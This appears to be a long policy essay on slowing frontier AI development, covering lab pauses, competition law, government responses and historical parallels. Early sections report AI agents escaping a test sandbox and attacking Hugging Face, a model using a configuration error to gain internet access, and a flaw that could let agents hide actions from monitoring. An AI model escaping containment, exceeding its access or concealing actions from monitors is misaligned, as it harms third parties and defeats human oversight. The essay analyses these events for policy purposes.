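In July about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced these measures on 18 August, said the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that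 run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI called the cost of the delays great but gave no figure for it. It did give a figure for one of the measures that followed, a new monitoring system that adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. Unlike a two-week pause, this extra computing continues for as long as the company keeps the system.

In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

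On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, reported further weaknesses found in a review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

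OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that it had resumed training. A rival that had agreed to stay paused for as long as OpenAI did, and that relied on OpenAI's announcements, would have paused for an extra 22 days, twice the length of OpenAI's own pause.

OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that the release had been due in October. A company that shelves a model loses the sales but keeps what it learned from the training, so the loss is hard to express in weeks.

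On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime (Business Today, *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*). More than 100 additional employees are moving to safety projects, after dozens moved earlier, mainly from the teams that train and run the models (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

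Anthropic has delayed the general release of some new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. After training a new model, it will wait 14 days before using it in research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The table compares these decisions with the leads Amodei described, taken as three months over American rivals and six to twelve months over Chinese ones. OpenAI gave no figure for its own lead when it announced the August pause, so the table uses Amodei's figures for both firms.

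| Decision | Length | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6- to 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos-class models, February to June | About 4 months | More than all of it | 33–67% |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models, summer | 2 weeks | 15% | 4–8% |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | 11 days | 12% | 3–6% |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, from November | At least 6 weeks | 46% | 12–23% |

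These percentages probably overstate how much of a lead the training pauses used up, because both companies kept some research going. But Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the usual lead may be shorter than three months, which would make the true share larger.

A six-week delay may be a real sacrifice for one company but do little to reduce the risk to everyone else. In Gan's model, a delay of that length by one of the three racing firms would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 74%. If all three waited, it would fall to about 72%.

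The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether Anthropic gave up much by its delay. Outsiders never saw the original date and won't see when training starts. Anthropic also released new versions of its main products in September and November, so customers had something new to buy. The post accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because its registration filing of 26 October mentioned a recent delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

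That filing also makes the 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares even weaker evidence that investors accept a slowdown, because they could have read about the delay five weeks before Amodei's essay. On the day the essay appeared, the index provider MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

Most of these pauses also served the firms' own interests, so a firm that looked only a year ahead could have made the same decisions. Amodei said the November delay was "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, could hand Anthropic's lead to a competitor. OpenAI was dealing with agents that had broken into another company's systems, which can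 lead to lawsuits and investigations.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects such decisions to spread through what he calls the "Race to the Top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to take more interest in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for a leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

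Zvi Mowshowitz likes the recruiting effect but thinks the strategy as a whole is not worth it, because it encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He also notes that OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, though he adds that neither has given evaluators quite that much access. A rival would give up far more by copying a delay than by copying a policy like this, because it could use the six weeks to catch up instead.

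### What US competition law allows

Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He favours a slower pace for everyone at the frontier. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei had asked in September for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of his proposal within hours.

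Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. It doesn't apply to a firm that slows down on its own, because there is no agreement. Several firms may also slow down at the same time without agreeing to, since the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour alone isn't enough to bring a conspiracy case.

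Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, ordinarily including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se* and condemn them without considering the firms' reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

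Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, reasoning that Congress had decided that competition produces better results, and that an industry could not claim as a defence that competition was too dangerous in its field.

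AI developers could reply that a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who aren't their customers, and that no customer can bargain over such a risk. Felstead thinks a court might view a pause more favorably if it responded to a failed safety test and had outside monitoring. A company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials don't object.

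The risk to the firms depends on the design of the pause. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would hear of the failure and pause work on similar models until the problem was understood and fixed. Felstead compares several ways to arrange such a pause.

| Arrangement | Risk under competition law |
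|---|---|
| Each firm decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each firm has a contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Uncertain, because one firm's failed test still holds back another firm's products |
| Firms formally agree to pause together | High, because a court may treat the pause as illegal *per se* |
| A statute requires the pause | Mostly disappears, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

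The same steps that make a pause more effective also make it more legally dangerous. Rivals need to commit themselves, report failures, check on each other and punish whoever cheats. These steps make cooperation last in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they are also evidence in court of an agreement and its terms.

Sharing technical information about threats is much easier to defend under competition law. In a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce that law, said companies could share information such as the signatures of known attacks and ways to defend against them with little legal risk, if the exchange was properly designed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement concerned technical data and not prices, output, costs or business plans. A warning about how a model escaped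 its sandbox is much like a warning about a computer virus, but telling a rival when the next model will be ready is not. The statement doesn't settle whether firms may coordinate on pace, capabilities or release dates.

AI companies already cooperate in some of the safer ways. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes an information-sharing arrangement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have also tested each other's models.

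The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some antitrust protection. It guarantees that courts will judge such research under the rule of reason, and firms that notify the government in advance can limit damages to actual losses. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this protection as only partial for firms that agree to slow down. An agreement not to do certain research is hard to present as a research venture.

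Lawyers disagree about how a court would describe a slowdown. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He would rely on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows competitors to limit themselves where a legitimate joint project requires it. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have made this defence harder by talking so much about slowing down, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He says in Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* that the companies could have stressed shared safety procedures and presented later releases as a consequence of them.

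That may be good legal advice, but it works only if the slowdown really is a side effect. A procedure that took two weeks would need no further agreement. But if the companies wanted to delay development for a year so that alignment research could catch up, the delay would be the purpose.

### When carmakers held back cleaner cars

Officials have reason to be suspicious when competitors say they are cooperating for the public's benefit. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over smog-control equipment. The companies had shared research and patents on pollution controls since the 1950s, and presented this as a joint effort to solve a public problem. The government alleged that they had agreed not to compete in developing the equipment, and to install it only on dates acceptable to all of them.

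One of the government's allegations was that the companies agreed in 1964 to try to delay exhaust controls on cars sold in California until the 1967 model year, although they could have installed them a year earlier. That summer the state approved four devices made by outside suppliers, which triggered a legal requirement for the 1966 models. The carmakers then found that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

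They settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. The settlement banned them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license existing patents free of charge. Because there was no trial, no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, or about $1 billion, for colluding with Daimler on diesel exhaust cleaning. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. The companies had met to discuss a system that cleans exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. The Commission found that between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the sizes of the fluid tanks and assured each other that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

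The carmakers' offence was agreeing not to compete on clean exhaust. The Commission accepted some of their other cooperation, telling them, for example, that they could agree on a standard opening for the AdBlue tank and develop some software jointly.

The carmakers limited how clean a car could be, whereas a pacing agreement would limit how fast AI developers could make their models more powerful, and would leave each developer free to be more careful than the rest. The developers have also asked for permission in public, which cartels don't usually do.

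Officials may find it hard to tell safety cooperation from collusion. Developers that agree on a common safety test could choose an easy one and promise not to go beyond it. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and former deputy head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns that an agreement not to deploy safety measures could expose developers to accusations of collusion. A slower race would also save them money. Each could keep selling its current model for longer, with less pressure to cut prices, whether or not the delay made anyone safer.

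Common standards can also shut out competitors. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company which helps decide how safe a model must be gains influence over when its rivals may sell theirs. Its example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let selected partners use an early version of Mythos to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. The restriction kept a dangerous tool away from attackers, but it also gave the partners something their competitors couldn't buy.

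In the smog case, carmakers could no longer credibly claim that they needed more time once outsiders showed that the equipment already existed. This suggests that independent evaluators could be a safeguard for AI by checking whether a paused model is dangerous and whether its developer is using the time to make it safer.

### Whether AI firms need an exemption

Enforcement officials have mostly resisted a special antitrust exemption for AI. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with such an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said that existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking a pretext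 to build a cartel.

Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, argued that AI firms don't need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. Mark Zuckerberg similarly expects developers to fix their models' behaviour because nobody will buy a dangerous product.

These arguments are persuasive about harm to a firm's own customers but weaker about harm to outsiders, whose losses customers have little reason to consider. A firm that makes its own product safe can still be hurt by a rival's accident. The arguments also do not show that competing firms would leave themselves enough time to make a new model safe.

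Felstead wants a narrow exception rather than a general exemption, with conditions that stop firms from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. He agrees that officials should distrust agreements among competitors. But he thinks legal uncertainty can prevent useful cooperation even if courts would eventually allow it, because cautious lawyers will advise against trying.

Official guidance could reduce that uncertainty, but the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines in December 2024. The FTC and the Justice Department began asking for views on new ones in February 2026 and had issued none by July. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's antitrust division, said in April that he was open to "creative solutions", but that his team still had to crack down on unlawful collaboration (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

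By the autumn the department had become more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, invited any frontier developer with a specific concern to discuss it, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Developers could also use its business review process, in which a company describes a plan and learns whether the department intends to challenge it. A favourable answer wouldn't stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing, and American officials can't make promises for the European Commission.

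OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and didn't believe the companies needed a waiver. This doesn't really contradict Amodei's request. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety and not a broader agreement to slow development.

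Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Bloomberg reported that the exemption had gone into the annual defence bill. Sharing such information is already the easiest kind of cooperation to defend. As reported, the proposal would make companies more confident about warning each other, but it wouldn't let them agree on a slower pace.

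Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, but also the least likely to come soon. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a specified level of capability, the firms would not need to agree with each other. The requirement would also bind American developers that had refused to join a voluntary pause.

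## How governments answered the firms' request for limits

AI developers spent the second half of 2026 asking the US government for limits that would bind all of them, and the Trump administration refused most of what they asked for. If governments plan for decades and firms for months, the government should have wanted limits more than the firms did.

### From the July letter to the White House Accord

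On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and institutions that a later slowdown would need. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

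The signatories' main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors and progress may outrun people's ability to control it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said they wanted the option to slow down, not a pause. A patient government could grant this request fairly easily, because developing the tools for a slowdown would not commit anyone to using them.

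In early September, OpenAI went further and asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before adjourning. It wanted the rules to include testing protocols, independent assessments, incident reports and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which was the only one it could take alone.

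Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. He had seen little point in the pause that some people proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

President Trump rejected the idea two days later. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that his administration already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies, TheWrap reported in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate.

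Growth was another reason. Trump told critics not to "kill the Golden Goose", and AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) notes that AI construction had accounted for a large share of economic growth in his second term. Share prices slipped that morning at the prospect of less construction. Vice President JD Vance distrusted the firms' motives. He found it odd that so many were begging for regulation and compared their requests to a Trojan horse.

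However, the administration had already held back particular models that summer. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. Nolan describes these decisions as made with few rules and little transparency. Such discretion lets officials act quickly, but developers can't predict what will trigger a suspension or whether rivals will be treated the same way.

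The administration eventually answered with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an independent outside auditor, and to put a board committee in charge. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the one-page text, which also says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

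Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The Accord provides for no government auditor or common test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and it lets each company set its own pace of development.

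The promises may still have some force, because a company that publicly claims to have outside audits but doesn't could face lawsuits for misleading customers or investors. Opinions differed on whether more should follow. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, seemed to regard the matter as settled, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

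### The proposals of October and November

Anthropic's lobbying in October did not match Amodei's essays. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says that the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock understands that people at Anthropic now call the draft a mistake, but he doesn't believe them.

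On 30 November, Amodei proposed much stronger legislation with five main elements. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in some detail:

- Companies would assess the risks every time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine every frontier model. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
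- All frontier developers would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning improvement without human involvement.
- A further rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The November plan would give the government far more power than the October draft. If a developer couldn't show that it can control a new model, but nobody had found evidence that the model was about to cause a disaster, officials could probably block it under the plan but not under the draft. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic has an obvious interest in this after its suspensions in the summer.

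For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days. If each generation takes four months to build, a new model can help with the next one for about 106 of those 120 days under Anthropic's rule, but for only 30 to 60 days under the proposed law. Research continues with the older model in the meantime. The rule would have more effect when progress was faster. If generations came every two months, a 60-day wait would stop each model from helping with its immediate successor at all.

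Hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

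Altman and Brockman would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. Developers can measure perplexity during training, well before release, which makes it a practical warning sign. But later training can make a model much better at hacking or planning without lowering its perplexity, and two firms' figures are comparable only if both use the same text and method. OpenAI would also use other evaluations.

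The essay mentions no law or regulator. It says that "society must answer" how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and that OpenAI had to make its safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. OpenAI published its own perplexity figures as a first step, but the essay did not require anyone else to do so.

None of the proposals for mandatory limits had become federal law by the start of December. Their chances had improved, because the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Democrats would try to regulate AI and that Trump would veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen that their inaction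 hurt them with voters.

### Regulatory capture

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. He also accused it of damaging start-ups by encouraging states to regulate. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that a California law the company had supported exempted developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

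The exemption matters because many safety rules cost about the same whatever a firm's size. A $20 million audit would take 20% of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million a year, but only about 0.03% of Anthropic's at its recent rate. Without an exemption, such a rule could protect the leading firms even if nobody intended it to. An exemption based on revenue still leaves a problem for challengers just above the threshold and for investors deciding whether to back them.

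The charge that leading firms want limits to keep newcomers out is weaker against a speed limit that restricts only models well beyond the current frontier. Such a rule slows the leaders first and gives others time to catch up, though the leaders might still welcome the savings.

Some critics doubt that the firms need a law. "They could just stop," the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote about the July letter, as The Next Web reported. Amodei argues for a law because even one developer defecting would put the public at risk.

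Other critics think the firms are asking for too little. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive regulations. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said that Amodei's waiting periods were too short and that nothing in his plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration.

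Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to testing models one at a time, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what a model might do later. According to Common Dreams, they fear that companies would continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". On this view, weak rules would be a kind of regulatory capture, because they would reassure the public while changing little.

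Approving models one by one keeps most of the benefits of AI if evaluators can usually recognise a dangerous model. If they often can't, a ban is safer, but Congress would need to define superintelligence in a way inspectors could apply before anyone had built it. A ban would also bind only companies within American jurisdiction, and a later Congress could repeal it.

### What other governments require

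Several governments had already passed laws like those the US Congress was still debating. These laws mostly concern safety procedures, incident reports and what companies offer the public.

| Government | Main duties of frontier developers | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure models, report serious incidents | Can restrict a model or remove it from the market |
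| California | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | None in the 2025 law |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | None in the law |
| China | Pass a security assessment and register before offering many services to the public | Can refuse permission before release |
| United Kingdom | No general AI law; developers test models with the AI Security Institute voluntarily | None specific to AI |

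California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, an amount Anthropic took in as revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at that quarter's rate.

The EU gained the power to enforce its rules on general AI models in August 2026. At the same time, it postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, although it was also under pressure to help European firms compete. The delays weaken the EU's rules significantly, but they leave in place the duties that matter most for frontier developers.

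China's requirements can delay a chatbot's release, and much of the government's concern is with political content. The requirements exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so a developer can train a more powerful model for internal use without passing the same assessment. The government does plan years ahead, but so far mostly to speed up the use of AI. A plan from August 2025 aims for adoption rates above 70% in important areas by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

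Britain has put more effort into international agreement than into a law of its own. It hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, where the United States, China and the EU signed a declaration that recognised the possibility of catastrophic harm. The government promised in 2024 to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed a law to do so. Britain, China and the EU could each argue with some justification that a limit on speed would achieve little without the United States, because most of the leading developers are American.

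### Reversals in Washington

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. According to AP, he did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026. So developers' duties to the federal government changed with the president, while their models kept becoming more capable.

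State regulation in the US was also a source of conflict. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Developers now have to plan without knowing whether state rules will survive or whether there will ever be a national rule.

Policy on chips changed even faster. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration set limits on exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world, and the Trump administration dropped them in May. In April it had restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for that market, but it lifted the restriction in the summer in return for 15% of the revenue. Phenomenal World (2025) quotes a letter in which security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep".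 In December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200, in return for 25% of the revenue.

The two presidents agreed on staying ahead. Six days before he left office, Biden promised in *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025) not to let America be "out-built" in AI. The American government has therefore been fairly steady in supporting more AI, while its approach to managing the danger has kept changing. A company can build a data centre expecting the next president to want it, but has much less reason to expect a safety rule to last.

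### How rivalry shortens a state's horizon

American policymakers often treat AI as a contest that only one country can win. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the underlying belief that whoever first reaches something like AGI will use it to secure a lasting strategic advantage. A government that believes this may neglect distant dangers even if it is patient.

Suppose a government discounts at 3% a year. Preventing a loss of 100 in ten years is then worth about 74 to it today. Now suppose it also thinks a rival may take a decisive lead at any time, at a rate of 0.2 a year, and that its own precautions would make no difference afterwards. The two rates add up, so the government values preventing the loss as though it discounted at 23% a year, and preventing it is worth only about 10 today.

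Such a government has good reason to spend heavily on power stations and chip factories that take years to finish, as long as they make a rival's victory less likely. An impatient government would neglect these too. However, this spending is imperfect evidence of patience, because construction also creates jobs before the next election.

The size of the American lead limits how much the country can slow down alone. Amodei puts the usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months, but he hopes to gain a year or two for safety work. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a two-year delay would leave the United States 12 to 18 months behind. They might slow down too, though, because some of their progress comes from training models on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation.

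Amodei proposes regulating AI at home while making it harder for China to catch up. He supports three bills to tighten export controls. Lawmakers were trying to add them to the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and already have a substantial lead in computing power. A longer lead would give American firms more time to be careful, provided they didn't use it to develop AI even faster.

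Anthropic's argument that democracies must develop powerful AI first also helps those who refuse regulation, because a politician can conclude from it that nothing should slow democracies down. Chinese leaders who see export controls as an attempt to keep their country behind have less reason to accept limits from the government that imposes those controls.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. Amodei applauded the channel in his November essay. As of early December, the talks were not publicly known to have produced any limit on the training or use of frontier models.

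A hotline could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents that escaped from an American laboratory attacked a Chinese network, the US government could explain that nobody had ordered the attack, but it would first have to know where the agents came from. According to Nolan, Hugging Face contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. A similar delay could matter much more between two nuclear powers.

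The channel does little to show whether either side is racing. A government can report every accident honestly while it secretly trains a much stronger model. To rule that out, each side would need a way to check the other's large computing sites or training runs, and Amodei himself treats verification as a serious obstacle. Governments could start working on verification before they agree on any limit, which is roughly what the July letter asked for.

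### Why the government refused

A short time horizon explains some of the refusal. Trump appealed to growth seven weeks before an election, and a slowdown would have quickly hurt share prices and construction. However, AP describes AI as already a political liability for him, with many voters opposed to data centres and worried about their jobs. If he had been thinking only about the November election, he might have done better to promise to restrain the companies.

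Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so even a president who cared only about his time in office would want to prevent such a disaster if he believed the warning. Trump and Vance seem not to have believed it. Vance said Americans shouldn't be "scared of anything" about AI.

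Fear of China better explains some of what officials did, and it fits their willingness to accept audits and a hotline, which do little to slow development. But a government that feared losing above all else would probably have kept its chip controls steady. Officials defended chip sales to China by arguing that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That could be a long-term strategy, but it looks less like one because the government took a share of the revenue.

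The firms' sincerity is harder to judge, because a company gives up nothing by asking for limits it expects governments to refuse. Brockman, who signed OpenAI's November essay, had helped fund Leading the Future, a political group launched in 2025 with more than $100 million that has fought supporters of state AI regulation. Anthropic supported California's law and gave $20 million to a group on the other side, but then promoted the October draft. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse the company of hype and regulatory capture.

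A request can also be both self-interested and sincere, and rules that spare the firms a race they don't want may benefit the public too. A government that suspected the firms' motives could have set stricter limits than they asked for, or exempted smaller competitors. Vance's suspicion was a better reason to read their proposals carefully than to have no binding rule.

Bullock suggests writing the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes, as a practical test of whether Anthropic would support it in public. The new Congress could do this in January, and a bill with a real chance of passing would make it risky for any company to ask for limits it didn't want.

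## National safety rules that bound every competitor

A common rule can make a precaution affordable even for firms that care only about this year's profit. Suppose ten firms each sell a product for £100, of which £5 is profit, and a precaution costs £4 per unit. A firm that takes the precaution alone must either give up most of its profit or charge £104 and lose customers to the other nine. If a law makes all ten take it, they can all charge about £104. Sales may fall a little, but customers will have no cheaper rival to switch to that skips the precaution.

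In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who cheats is punished later, when its rival stops cooperating. A law can punish cheating with a fine instead. With Axelrod's payoffs, a firm that cheats while the others hold back gains 5 − 3 = 2 in that round. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a fine above 4 makes cheating unprofitable, however little the firm cares about the next round. This works only if the fine comes quickly and the firm can pay it.

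### Working hours in British mills

Children in early textile mills often worked twelve or more hours a day among unguarded machines. Many owners claimed they needed children to keep their products competitive, according to the economic historian Carolyn Tuttle. If only one owner had shortened the working day, his costly machinery would have stood idle while his rivals' machines ran.

Britain's first factory law, in 1802, covered only apprentices and left enforcement to local magistrates, some of whom owned mills. As Marx notes in *Capital Volume One*, an Act of 1831 had to bar cotton-mill owners and their fathers, sons and brothers from judging cases under the factory law.

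The Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine. It limited those aged 9 to 13 to 48 hours a week, and those aged 13 to 18 to 12 hours a day. It also created four inspectors who could impose penalties, but they had 4,000 mills to cover, and owners widely evaded the law, according to the UK Parliament. At one mill every working day, an inspector would have needed more than three years to visit his share.

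Cotton spinners' unions and Tory reformers such as Lord Ashley, later the Earl of Shaftesbury, campaigned for shorter hours. Some employers may also have gained from the 1833 Factory Act. Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, argues that the Act favoured steam-powered mills over water-powered ones. Water mills stopped when rivers ran low and made up the lost time with longer days afterwards, which the Act made harder.

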